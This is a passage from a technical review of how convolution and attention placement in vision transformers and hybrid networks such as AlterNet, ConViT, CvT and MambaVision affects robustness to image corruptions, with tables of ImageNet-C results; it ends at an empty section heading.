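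*Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) showed that this smoothing is not inevitable and depends on the learned value and output matrices. In the two-token example, let a single number *h* stand for both matrices. With the residual connection, one layer multiplies the mean by 1 + *h* and the difference by 1 + 0.4*h*. If *h* is 0.5, these factors are 1.5 and 1.2, so the tokens become relatively more alike. If *h* is −0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.8, so the difference grows relative to the mean.

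Their proof leaves out normalisation layers and per-position networks, but they also measured trained transformers that contain both. The table gives the measured change in the ratio of remainder to mean for each type of layer.

| Network | Training data | Attention | Per-position network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | CIFAR-100 | −0.165 | +0.425 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet | −0.123 | +0.175 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | −0.535 | +0.061 |
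| DeiT-B | ImageNet | −0.961 | +0.258 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | +0.008 | +0.624 |
| DeiT3-L | ImageNet | −1.012 | −0.604 |

Attention smooths the features in five of the six networks and has almost no effect in ViT-L. In ViT-Ti, however, the tokens still grow less alike with depth, because other layers outweigh this smoothing.

Later work still describes attention as a low-pass filter. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) subtracts the attention filter from one that passes every frequency, and uses the resulting high-pass filter to restore detail. But Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, found no steady loss of frequency information with depth. They trained linear models on a network's features to predict how an image's energy was spread over 12 frequency bands. In two CLIP networks and DINOv2, another large vision transformer, the predictions were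 most accurate at middle depth and got worse towards the output. A smooth feature map can still encode that an image has fine texture, so this result doesn't contradict the amplitude measurements.

### What smoothing predicts about placement

The layer measurements moderately support placing attention late in the network. If ViT's first attention layers act much like convolution, replacing them with convolution should do little harm, and FAN-Hybrid's nearly unchanged mCE is consistent with this. CAFormer's lower mCE fits the smoothing in later layers. However, the variance peaks in ResNet suggest placing attention at the end of every stage, not only in the last stages.

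In the DeiT-Ti variants of Mao and colleagues, moving attention to finer grids raised mCE, even though averaging alone would reduce noise more on those grids. With equal weights, attention could reduce the variance of independent noise to 1/3,136 of its original value on a 56×56 grid, but only to 1/49 on a 7×7 grid.

Many classifiers also average all their tokens just before the final decision. This alone reduces independent noise to $v/n$, the lowest value that any set of weights adding up to one can reach. An attention layer with fixed weights just before this average can't reduce the noise further. If late attention helps, it must do so differently, perhaps by reducing noise in the tokens before a nonlinear layer or by giving more weight to informative tokens.

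Blur is harder for the smoothing account to explain. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy on each type of corruption for DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe. The two networks are similar in size and have clean accuracies of 79.9% and 79.0%.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 42.2% | 57.2% | +15.0 |
| Impulse noise | 36.8% | 55.0% | +18.2 |
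| Defocus blur | 40.1% | 48.9% | +8.8 |
| Motion blur | 42.1% | 52.6% | +10.5 |
| Frost | 42.3% | 60.7% | +18.4 |
| Fog | 53.9% | 61.1% | +7.2 |
| JPEG compression | 59.3% | 64.0% | +4.7 |

(ResNet-50's accuracies over all 16 corruptions average 47.5%, but the paper lists the average as 50.6%, so some of these gaps may be too large.)

DeiT-S has a big advantage on noise, as we would expect from averaging. But defocus and motion blur remove high frequencies, and further averaging can't restore them. DeiT-S may do better on blurred images because it relies more on coarse shapes, which survive both noise and blur. Park and Kim suggest that attention favours such low-frequency information. If so, the advantage comes partly from what the network has learned to recognise, not only from filtering out noise.

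Fog is smooth, so DeiT-S's smaller advantage there is consistent with ViT's weakness against low-frequency noise. Frost shows the largest gap in the table, and neither explanation clearly accounts for it. FAN-Hybrid handles noise better than FAN-ViT even though its early stages are convolutional, so early convolution doesn't necessarily let more noise through.

High-frequency noise may also be a small part of the problem in practice. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) studied models that answer text prompts about images. It found that the vast majority of real-world perturbations were low-frequency, and that high-frequency corruptions changed the models' behaviour least in three of four experimental runs. These results concern attention between text and image, so they may not apply to image classifiers.

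### Does the form of the weights matter?

If positive weights that add up to one are what protects a network, other ways of computing attention should change its robustness. Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Attention Matters*, compared softmax with linear attention and three other alternatives in a ViT:

- Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, so the weights need not add up to one.
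- Cosine attention uses the angle between query and key.
- Doubly stochastic attention also makes the total weight that each token receives equal to one, so a few tokens can't dominate.

The researchers trained the networks on clean images and tested them on images with added fog. The table gives accuracy in fog, with retention in brackets. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attention | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
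|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 67.0% (75.6%) | 33.5% (51.5%) | 63.0% (81.8%) |
| Doubly stochastic | 67.2% (76.4%) | 29.0% (49.0%) | 63.5% (84.3%) |
| Linear | 68.0% (76.3%) | 21.5% (39.1%) | 58.0% (76.3%) |
| Cosine | 64.0% (72.0%) | 32.0% (51.6%) | 56.0% (74.5%) |
| Sigmoid | 61.5% (70.4%) | 24.0% (41.7%) | 49.0% (72.1%) |

Doubly stochastic attention, which Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues call the most robust, beats softmax by a small margin on two datasets in this setting and does worse than softmax on CIFAR-100. Its advantage is clearer when the training images also have fog, which the rules of ImageNet-C don't allow. It then keeps 95.5% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.5% for cosine attention, the next best.

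The later experiments used fog because the five mechanisms had differed little under Gaussian noise in the initial ones. Averaging should help most against independent noise, but sigmoid attention does not compute a true average because its weights need not add up to one. The lack of a clear difference therefore suggests that weights adding up to one are not essential for robustness to noise.

In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) changed which tokens receive weight but kept the weights positive. They computed a second set of weights that are largest for the worst matches and subtracted a learned multiple of these from the softmax weights. They then set negative results to nearly zero and rescaled each row to add up to one. They trained a ViT-S and a DeiT-S with and without this change, three times each. Clean accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points,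 but the modified networks had the lowest relative mCE on ImageNet-C and on a second set of corruptions.

The low-pass theorem applies to both the original and the modified weights, so it can't explain this improvement. The modified ViT-S attends more to the object and less to the background. Among the most strongly attended parts of an image, the object's share of attention is more than 25 percentage points higher than in the original network.

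## Does alternating convolution and attention work better than separating them?

There is no good evidence that alternation works better on corrupted images. Park and Kim found that AlterNet, the best-known alternating design, beat purely convolutional networks on CIFAR-100-C, but they didn't compare it with a network that had the same number of attention blocks grouped at the end. *MambaVision* did make that kind of comparison and got higher accuracy with grouped attention, but it paired attention with Mamba instead of convolution and tested only on clean images.

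### Removing layers from trained networks

AlterNet is based on an experiment in which Park and Kim removed one layer at a time from trained networks and measured how far accuracy fell. In ResNet, removing a 3×3 convolution reduced accuracy more in early stages than in late ones, and more at the beginning of a stage than at its end. In Swin, they removed either an attention layer or a per-position network. Accuracy fell when they removed a per-position network at the beginning of a stage or an attention layer at the end of one.

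The pattern repeated from stage to stage. Features were also similar within a stage and changed between stages in ResNet, Swin and PiT, but not in ViT, which has only one stage. Park and Kim concluded that a multi-stage network behaves like several small networks in series. Most hybrid designers at the time, including Dai and colleagues, put attention near the end of the whole network. If each stage acts as a small network, attention should also help at the end of each stage, where it can smooth the features before the network downsamples them. The variance peaks in ResNet, which also occurred at the ends of stages, supported this placement.

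A similar test from November 2026 gives this idea little support. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* replaced the output of each attention block in Swin-T with its average over 256 images. As a control, it shuffled the channels of the change this made to the output, which produced a random disturbance of the same size in the same place. The table shows the loss of ImageNet accuracy in percentage points.

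| Stage | First block, removed | First block, random disturbance | Last block, removed | Last block, random disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Removing the first attention block of a stage lowered accuracy more than removing the last in three of the four stages. At most positions, the random disturbance lowered accuracy about as much as the removal did, so the test mainly measures how sensitive the network is at that position. The two clear exceptions were the last block of stage 2, whose removal lowered accuracy twice as much as the random disturbance, and the last block of stage 4, whose removal lowered it less than half as much.

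Park and Kim deleted layers instead of inserting an average, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also didn't control for the size of the disturbance, so their experiment doesn't prove that attention is especially useful at the end of a stage.

Removing layers one at a time can also understate what they contribute together. In MambaVision-T, the losses from removing each of the six attention blocks separately add up to 3.0 points, but removing all six at once causes a loss of 20.6 points. The network can apparently compensate for one missing block but not for all six.

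### Turning ResNet-50 into AlterNet

Park and Kim give three rules for adding attention to a convolutional network:

1. Starting from the end of the network, replace every other convolution block with an attention block.
2. If a new attention block doesn't improve the results, move to the end of an earlier stage and replace a block there.
3. Use more heads and more channels for attention in later stages.

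ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages. Park and Kim first add a convolution block to the last stage to give it an even number of blocks. Following the first rule, they then replace the last and second blocks of stage 4 with attention blocks, followed by the last block of stage 3. On CIFAR-100, a second attention block in stage 3 lowers accuracy, so they follow the second rule and make the next replacement at the end of stage 2. The finished network has four attention blocks.

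The ImageNet version has six. Applying the first rule six times puts two in stage 4, three in stage 3 and one in stage 2.

| Stage | ResNet-50 | AlterNet, CIFAR-100 | AlterNet, ImageNet | Heads per attention block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CCC | CCC | CCC | 3 (unused) |
| 2 | CCCC | CCCA | CCCA | 6 |
| 3 | CCCCCC | CCCCCA | CACACA | 12 |
| 4 | CCC | CACA | CACA | 24 |

The CIFAR-100 version alternates less than its name suggests. It has 13 convolution blocks and four attention blocks, two of them in the last stage. Replacing every other block throughout the network would produce something close to Swin.

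Park and Kim attribute the different numbers of attention blocks to the shape of the training loss. On small datasets, ViT is harder to optimise because its loss curves downward in many directions early in training. More data removes much of this downward curvature. Attention also makes the loss flatter, which they associate with better accuracy on new images. A network trained on a large dataset can therefore use more attention before the disadvantages outweigh the benefits.

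Replacing convolution blocks with attention blocks doesn't slow the network down. The two need almost the same amount of computation, and AlterNet processes 473 CIFAR-100 images per second in training, 20% more than the ResNet-50 it is based on.

### The placement sweep

To choose the positions, Park and Kim replaced blocks one by one and measured accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images. Attention in stage 4 raised accuracy, and so did a single attention block at the end of stage 2. Two or more attention blocks in stage 3 lowered it.

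They didn't score the sweep on corrupted images, and the best positions for attention may be different on those images. When Mao and colleagues moved some of DeiT-Ti's attention to a 28×28 grid, clean accuracy improved, but mean corruption error (mCE) also rose. AlterNet's stage 2 attention block works on a grid of the same size on ImageNet. The convolutions before that block may prevent a similar rise in mCE, but a search based on clean accuracy can't show whether they do.

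The differences in the sweep may also be too small to trust. Steinbach, Gernhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties*, read the accuracies off the published plot and added error bars. For a network with accuracy *p* on *n* test images, they estimate the margin of error as

$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, and an ordinary ResNet in Park and Kim's study reached about 78% accuracy. These values give a margin of 0.8 points, so the intervals of two networks overlap unless their accuracies differ by about 1.6 points. The interval of every network with attention overlapped that of the network without it.

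One network can be better than another even if their intervals overlap. For two independent measurements, a difference of about 1.15 points would be statistically significant at the 95% level. Because all the networks classified the same images, a test that compares them image by image could detect smaller differences. Steinbach and colleagues recommend such a test.

However, the formula leaves out variation between training runs. When three networks were trained on 20 splits of Imagenette with six random seeds each, accuracy varied more than the formula predicts. The gain in stage 2 and the loss in stage 3 could therefore both be due to chance.

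Another limitation of the sweep is that each network builds on the previous ones. Park and Kim add attention to stage 2 only after adding it to later stages, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of a stage 2 block. It also includes no network with four attention blocks in a row at the end, which would be the natural comparison for AlterNet's layout.

### AlterNet on corrupted images

Park and Kim tested the finished network on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C and published the results as points on two plots, without giving the numerical values. Both plots show mean accuracy, not mCE.

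AlterNet did better than the convolutional baselines on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100-C, even though plain vision transformers do worse than convolutional networks on such a small dataset. Those baselines include ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet. On ImageNet, AlterNet improved significantly on ResNet and was about as accurate as Swin. The other ImageNet baselines include ResNeXt, ConViT-Ti and LeViT-128S.

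The comparison with ResNet is the most informative because Park and Kim trained both networks themselves with the same recipe, whereas for ImageNet they downloaded Swin already trained. But AlterNet has one more block than a standard ResNet-50, and it improves on clean images as well as corrupted ones. Without the numbers, we can't calculate retention or tell how much of the gain on corrupted images comes from better classification in general.

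The converted ResNet of d'Ascoli and colleagues, which has attention only in its last stage, is a rough counterpart with separated operators. Its gain on ImageNet-C grew almost linearly with corruption severity and was especially large when low contrast, bad weather or blur made objects less sharp. Park and Kim average over all corruptions and severities, so their results can't show whether alternating convolution and attention has the same strengths.

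### Local and global attention windows

AlterNet uses Swin's windowed attention. Swin shifts its windows between blocks so that information can cross window borders. AlterNet leaves out the shift, but its convolution blocks can carry information across the borders.

On CIFAR-100, AlterNet's attention windows are 4×4 tokens. If the grid shrinks from 32×32 to 4×4 over the four stages, as is usual for a ResNet on these images, a window in the last stage covers the whole grid, and the attention is local only in stages 2 and 3.

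Park and Kim tested neighbourhood size on a ViT with an 8×8 grid, not on AlterNet. Each token attended to a square of tokens around it. The 5×5 square was more robust than the 3×3 square on CIFAR-100-C and had lower clean error than full 8×8 attention.

Mao and colleagues' corruption result is compatible with Park and Kim's, although the two seem to disagree about local attention. Park and Kim compared a small neighbourhood with a larger one, while Mao and colleagues compared local windows with full attention and found that local windows raised DeiT-Ti's mCE. In both experiments, the network with wider attention handled corruption better.

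The real disagreement is about clean accuracy, where local attention helped on CIFAR-100 but cost DeiT-Ti 3.1 points on ImageNet. There are at least two possible reasons:

- **The amount of training data.** Park and Kim argue that full attention is harder to train on small datasets, and CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images. ImageNet has about 25 times as many, so restricting attention may bring less benefit there.
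- **The shape of the neighbourhood.** In Park and Kim's ViT, the square moves with the token. With a 5×5 square, information travels two tokens per block and can cross the 8×8 grid in four blocks. With fixed windows, two neighbouring tokens on opposite sides of a border can't attend to each other, and DeiT-Ti has no convolution between its attention blocks to connect them.

DeiT-Ti's higher mCE may also reflect a general loss of accuracy more than a specific weakness to corruption. Mao and colleagues trained other versions of the network that kept full attention but lost a similar amount of clean accuracy.

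| Version of DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.2% | 71.1 |
| Local windows | 69.1% | 76.9 |
| Full attention, one head | 69.0% | 79.5 |
| Full attention, no position information | 68.3% | 82.4 |

The one-head network has almost the same clean accuracy as the network with local windows, but its mCE is 2.6 points higher. By this comparison, local windows raise corruption error no more than we would expect from the drop in clean accuracy. Under adversarial attack, local windows lower accuracy from 22.3% to 21.0% for FGSM but raise it from 6.2% to 9.0% for the multi-step PGD.

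The choice of window may matter less in a hybrid. *MambaVision* compared 7×7 and 14×14 windows in stage 3, where the larger window covers the whole grid. Clean accuracy was 82.2% and 82.3% respectively, but the comparison didn't include corrupted images. The Mamba blocks in that stage can carry information between windows, much as AlterNet's convolution blocks can.

### MaxViT and MambaVision

MaxViT, a hybrid from 2022, mixes convolution and attention more finely than AlterNet. Each block applies convolution, then attention within small windows, then attention among tokens spaced evenly across the image. All four stages use this block, so the network applies attention even at high resolution.

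*MambaVision* lists a clean accuracy of 84.9% for MaxViT-B, which has 120 million parameters and needs 23.4 billion multiply-adds. CAFormer-B36, with attention only in its last two stages, reaches 85.5% with 99 million parameters and 23.2 billion multiply-adds. The network that separates convolution and attention is slightly more accurate here, but the two networks have different blocks and training recipes, and these figures don't measure robustness to corruption.

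MambaVision's own placement experiment is better controlled because all versions have 31.8 million parameters and differ only in the order of the attention (A) and Mamba (M) blocks in stages 3 and 4.

| Placement | Order within a stage | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Varies | 81.3% |
| Alternating, attention first | AMAMAMAM | 81.4% |
| Attention in the first half | AAAAMMMM | 81.5% |
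| Alternating, attention last | MAMAMAMA | 81.6% |
| Attention in the last quarter | MMMMMMAA | 81.9% |
| Attention in the last half | MMMMAAAA | 82.3% |

The layout that alternates convolution and attention and ends with attention is the closest to AlterNet's. It scored 0.7 points below the layout with the same number of attention blocks grouped in the last half. The formula that Steinbach and colleagues used gives a margin of about 0.34 points for 50,000 ImageNet images, so the two intervals do not quite overlap. This margin leaves out variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one result per layout.

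Both papers support attention at the end of a stage but differ on what should come before it. Park and Kim put a convolution between one attention block and the next, while MambaVision's best version has four attention blocks in a row.

Mamba and convolution may be similar enough for the MambaVision result to be relevant. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* held constant the parts of Mamba that normally depend on the image, which turned each Mamba scan into a convolution along the sequence of tokens. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, compared with 3.9 points when all the Mamba blocks were disabled, so a fixed convolution can preserve about 70% of the accuracy that is lost without Mamba in this network. But the convolution needs a long kernel. Cutting the kernel to 32 positions lowered accuracy by at least another 1.4 points, and AlterNet's 3×3 convolutions are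 far more local than that.

The same study tested MambaVision-T on 10,000 images with four ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. Under Gaussian noise, removing the first Mamba block in stage 3 lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than a random disturbance of the same size. Removing the first attention block in that stage lowered it by 4.0 points less than the random disturbance. In this network, much of the processing specific to handling noise seems to happen in the Mamba blocks before the attention. The study did not compare this network with an alternating version.

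Malik and colleagues tested MambaVision on all of ImageNet-C, scaling the errors by those of ResNet-50. They found that the Mamba family, which includes MambaVision and the attention-free VMamba, lost less accuracy on average than Swin and ConvNeXt. MambaVision did much worse when they blanked out parts of the image. With each image divided into a 16×16 grid and 90% of the patches missing, MambaVision-T classified 2.0% correctly, compared with 16.7% for ConvNeXt-T, 34.8% for VMamba-T and 47.2% for Swin-T. These networks differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps to where MambaVision places its attention.

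## What happens when convolution is built into the transformer block, as in ConViT and CvT?

Convolution can lower corruption error even when every block has attention, but the effect depends on where in the block it is placed. Adding it to the feed-forward network after attention lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of three transformers by 2.2 to 6.7 points. ConViT, whose attention layers are initialized to act like convolutions, has a lower mCE than DeiT at every size, though extra heads or parameters explain part of the gap. CvT-13, which applies convolution before attention, has a higher mCE than DeiT-S.

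### ConViT's gated attention

ConViT is a DeiT in which the first ten of the twelve attention layers begin training as approximate convolutions. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, reasoned that convolution helps a network learn from few images but may hold it back when there are many. They therefore built a layer that can keep or abandon its convolution-like weights during training. In head *h*, the attention weight from token *i* to token *j* is

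$$A_{ij} = (1-\sigma(\lambda_h))\,\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j) + \sigma(\lambda_h)\,\mathrm{softmax}_j(v_h \cdot r_{ij})$$

The content part is ordinary attention between queries and keys. The position part depends only on the offset between the two tokens, which the fixed vector $r_{ij}$ encodes. The gate σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each part contributes. Each head learns its own λ and its own three-number vector $v_h$.

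At the start of training, the position part gives a token at offset δ a weight proportional to

$$\exp(-\alpha \lVert \delta - \Delta_h \rVert^2)$$

so each head concentrates on the tokens around one offset, $\Delta_h$. The constant α sets how sharply. On a large grid, a head with α = 1 gives 32% of its position weight to the target token and 12% to each of the four nearest ones. With α = 2, the target gets 62%.

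ConViT-S has nine heads, one for each offset in a 3×3 kernel. ConViT-Ti has four, for a 2×2 kernel, and ConViT-B has 16, for a 4×4 kernel. Unlike a single head, the whole layer can subtract one neighbour from another, because it multiplies each head's output by a separate learned matrix before adding the results.

CoAtNet adds its position term inside the softmax, whereas ConViT combines position and content after it. d'Ascoli and colleagues also tried adding them inside, but the large position scores from the convolutional initialization outweighed the content scores. That version of ConViT-B outperformed DeiT-B early in training but fell behind later. ConViT's gate prevents this by giving content an explicit share of the attention. Every λ starts at 1, so the initial split is 73% position and 27% content.

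In principle, the gate could also protect against corruption. Noise can change the queries and keys but not the positional part of the attention, so with a gate of 0.73, noise can redirect at most 27% of a token's attention. However, the values that the layer averages would still be noisy, and many gates fall during training, which would weaken this protection.

The last two layers of ConViT use plain attention. DeiT classifies an image from an extra token that has no position in the image, so position-based attention doesn't suit it. ConViT adds this token only after the tenth layer.

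### What the gates learn at each depth

After training on ImageNet, only the early layers still use position (the first four in ConViT-Ti, five in ConViT-S and six in ConViT-B). From there to the tenth layer, the average gate is close to zero. Within an early layer, some heads rely on position and others on content.

d'Ascoli and colleagues checked this by switching off one part of the attention in a trained ConViT-Ti, which normally has 73.1% clean accuracy.

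| Gated layers changed | Accuracy without content | Accuracy without position |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 46.8% |

Attention in the first layers depends about equally on content and position, while in the later layers it depends mostly on content. A plain DeiT develops a similar pattern without convolutional initialization. Its attention becomes more local in all layers during the first epochs, then spreads out again in the upper layers.

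The converted ResNets in *Transformed CNNs* use the same gated layers, but only in the last stage. In a converted ResNet270-RS with four such layers, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that the first stayed mostly convolutional and the others shifted towards content-based attention. Both results fit the usual order of convolution before attention. But training adjusted the gates to classify ordinary images, so they don't show which order is best for corrupted ones.

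The convolutional initialization itself adds little clean accuracy when there is plenty of data. In a larger pair with 48 million parameters each, ConViT reached 82.2% and DeiT 79.1%. A ConViT without the convolutional initialization or trainable gates still reached 81.6%. With a tenth of the training images, the initialization and gates mattered more. ConViT scored 59.7%, the version without them 54.6%, and DeiT 47.8%. This DeiT may be a weak baseline, since the standard DeiT-S is less than half its size and reaches 79.8% on the full data.

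### ConViT and DeiT on corrupted images

Mao and colleagues tested both families on ImageNet-C. Each table cell lists DeiT first and ConViT second. The head counts come from the ConViT paper.

| Size | Parameters (millions) | Heads | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Reduction in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti | 5.7 / 5.7 | 3 / 4 | 72.2 / 73.3 | 71.1 / 68.4 | 2.7 |
| S | 22.1 / 27.8 | 6 / 9 | 79.9 / 81.5 | 54.6 / 49.8 | 4.8 |
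| B | 86.6 / 86.5 | 12 / 16 | 82.0 / 82.4 | 48.5 / 46.9 | 1.6 |

The largest reduction in mCE, 4.8 points, is in the S pair, where ConViT has 26% more parameters than DeiT. We can estimate how much of this comes from size from how DeiT's mCE falls as DeiT grows. Adding 26% more parameters lowers mCE by about 1.0 point on the trend from DeiT-S to DeiT-B, and by about 2.8 points on the steeper trend from DeiT-Ti to DeiT-S. That leaves about 2.0 to 3.8 points that size does not explain.

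The two Ti models are the same size, but ConViT-Ti has more heads. When Mao and colleagues gave DeiT-Ti four heads, like ConViT-Ti, its clean accuracy rose to 73.1% and its mCE fell to 69.0. This shrinks ConViT-Ti's advantage from 2.7 points to 0.6, which is too small to count as evidence from a single pair. ConViT also has more heads in the B pair, but there is no such control for that pair.

*Transformed CNNs* reports plain accuracy on ImageNet-C for the two larger pairs. ConViT-S classifies 59.5% of corrupted images correctly and DeiT-S 55.4%, while ConViT-B reaches 61.9% and DeiT-B 60.7%. These gaps agree well with the mCE results. ConViT also has higher retention than DeiT, at 73.0% against 69.3% in the S pair and 75.1% against 74.0% in the B pair, so its advantage is proportionally larger on corrupted images than on clean ones.

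The same table shows that networks with gated attention can differ widely in robustness. The converted ResNet50-RS has nearly the same clean accuracy as ConViT-S (81.0% against 81.5%), but it classifies only 48.0% of corrupted images correctly, 11.5 points below ConViT-S. ConViT-S has gated attention in many more blocks, but the two networks were also trained very differently, so we can't attribute the gap to placement.

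### CvT's convolution before attention

*CvT* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses convolution in two places. The model is a transformer with three stages, on grids of 56×56, 28×28 and 14×14 tokens. One place is the start of each stage, where a convolution turns overlapping patches into tokens. The first stage uses 7×7-pixel patches spaced four pixels apart, so neighbouring tokens share some pixels.

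The other convolution is inside the attention layer. An ordinary transformer computes each query, key and value from one token. CvT first applies a 3×3 depthwise convolution, so the query becomes

$$q_i = W_q \sum_{\delta \in N} w_\delta \odot x_{i+\delta}$$

where ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step.) The keys and values have their own kernels. If a kernel simply averaged its nine tokens, it would cut the variance of independent noise to a ninth before any matching took place. Training can choose other weights, though, including ones that amplify noise.

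With 384 channels, each added kernel has 3,456 weights, about 2% of the 147,456 in the matrix that follows it. CvT also computes keys and values at only every second position in each direction. On the 56×56 grid, it therefore compares each of the 3,136 queries with 784 keys, which cuts the number of query-key pairs from 9.8 million to 2.5 million.

CvT's convolutional projections and overlapping patches both improved accuracy on clean images. CvT-13, the smaller standard version, has 13 blocks and reaches 81.6%. Replacing the convolutional projections with ordinary ones lowered accuracy to 80.6%, and most of the difference came from the last stage, which has ten of the blocks. Replacing the overlapping patches with non-overlapping ones lowered it to 80.7%, or 81.1% with added position information. The standard CvT needs no added position information, and adding it to every stage gave 81.5%.

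Wu and colleagues hoped that convolution would improve robustness too, but they didn't test CvT on ImageNet-C. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran that test with the official weights in *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*. Their mCEs for DeiT, Swin-T and PiT match those of Mao and colleagues after rounding, so the two sets of results seem to be on the same scale.

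| Network | Finest grid with attention | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 14×14 | 22.0 | 79.8% | 54.6 |
| CvT-13 | 56×56 | 20.0 | 81.6% | 57.1 |
| CvT-21 | 56×56 | 31.6 | 82.5% | 53.5 |
| Swin-T | 56×56 | 28.3 | 81.2% | 62.0 |
| PVT-Small | 56×56 | 24.5 | 79.8% | 66.9 |
| PVTv2-B2 | 56×56 | 25.4 | 82.0% | 52.6 |

CvT-13 is 1.8 points more accurate than DeiT-S on clean images, but its mCE is 2.5 points higher. CvT-21 has a slightly lower mCE than DeiT-S but is over 40% larger. CvT-21 has a higher mCE than ConViT-S (53.5 against 49.8), although it is larger and more accurate on clean images.

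CvT's fine grids may be the reason, since attention at high resolution also raised mCE in the DeiT-Ti variants. CvT-13 does well compared with Swin-T and PVT-Small, which also start on a 56×56 grid, so convolution may offset some of the harm. However, these networks differ in too many ways to establish that, and no published experiment seems to remove CvT's convolutions and measure the change in mCE.

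PVTv2 is a closer comparison because it is a revision of PVT. According to Tian and colleagues, it adds overlapping patches and a convolution in the small network after attention. PVTv2-B2's mCE is 14.3 points lower than PVT-Small's, and its clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher.

### A convolutional stem or a convolutional feed-forward layer?

The feed-forward layer, a small network after attention, normally processes each token separately. It expands the token to more channels, applies a nonlinear function and then reduces the number of channels. The convolutional version adds a depthwise convolution after the expansion, which mixes information between neighbouring tokens in every block.

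Mao and colleagues added this layer and a convolutional stem to DeiT-Ti one at a time. Both follow a design from *Incorporating Convolution Designs into Visual Transformers* (2021). The table also includes versions of DeiT-Ti with more heads, which show what mCE to expect at a given clean accuracy.

| Version of DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.2% | 71.1 |
| Convolutional stem | 73.6% | 69.2 |
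| Convolutional feed-forward layer | 73.9% | 65.0 |
| 6 heads | 73.4% | 68.5 |
| 8 heads | 73.9% | 67.7 |

The convolutional stem lowers mCE by 1.9 points, but the versions with more heads do slightly better at similar clean accuracy. The stem therefore seems to improve robustness only by making the classifier better in general. It also doesn't improve robustness in every network, since Wang, Bai and colleagues made purely convolutional networks more robust partly by giving them a patch stem (*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, 2022).

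The convolutional feed-forward layer lowers mCE by 6.1 points. Even compared with the eight-head network, which has the same clean accuracy, the network with this layer has an mCE 2.7 points lower. The extra weights can't explain this, because 3×3 kernels in all twelve blocks would add only about 83,000 to DeiT-Ti's 5.7 million. The layer also raises accuracy under adversarial attack, from 22.3% to 31.9% for FGSM and from 6.2% to 12.7% for PGD.

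### The same changes in larger transformers

Tian and colleagues made similar changes to DeiT-S and Swin-T. To make the patches overlap, they extended each patch by one, two or four pixels on every side without changing the number of tokens. The table gives the extension with the lowest mCE for each network.

| Change | DeiT-S, clean accuracy | DeiT-S, mCE | Swin-T, clean accuracy | Swin-T, mCE |
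|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 54.6 | 81.2% | 62.0 |
| Overlapping patches | 80.5% | 52.4 | 81.5% | 56.1 |
| Convolutional feed-forward layer | 79.9% | 52.4 | 81.8% | 55.3 |
| Both | 80.0% | 52.3 | 82.0% | 54.1 |

In DeiT-S, the convolutional feed-forward layer lowers mCE by 2.2 points with almost no change in clean accuracy. This is the clearest sign that convolution can improve robustness separately from general accuracy. The reduction is about three times as large in Swin-T, possibly because the convolution can cross window borders within a block and Swin-T's attention can't.

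The benefits overlap. In DeiT-S, using both changes is hardly better than using either one, which suggests that they correct much the same weakness. (The combined network extends the patches by two pixels instead of one, which by itself gives an mCE of 53.1.)

The unmodified networks have exactly the same scores as the official releases, so Tian and colleagues probably didn't retrain them. Small differences in training could therefore account for part of the gains. Each figure also seems to come from a single run.

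Results for individual corruptions show where DeiT-S improves. These are corruption errors on the AlexNet scale.

| Corruption | DeiT-S | Overlapping patches | Convolutional feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 59.1 | 52.1 | 50.5 |
| JPEG compression | 60.4 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 46.3 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Motion blur | 57.9 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| Frost | 46.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 |

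Both changes improve robustness to pixelation more than to any other corruption. Pixelation accounts for about a quarter of the total improvement from the convolutional feed-forward layer. FAN-Hybrid did worse on pixelation than FAN-ViT, but convolution itself can't be the cause, since adding it to the feed-forward layer helps.

Larger patches alone don't explain the improvement on noise. Extending a 16×16 patch by one pixel on each side raises its pixel count from 256 to 324, which allows only a little more averaging.

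### Position information or local mixing?

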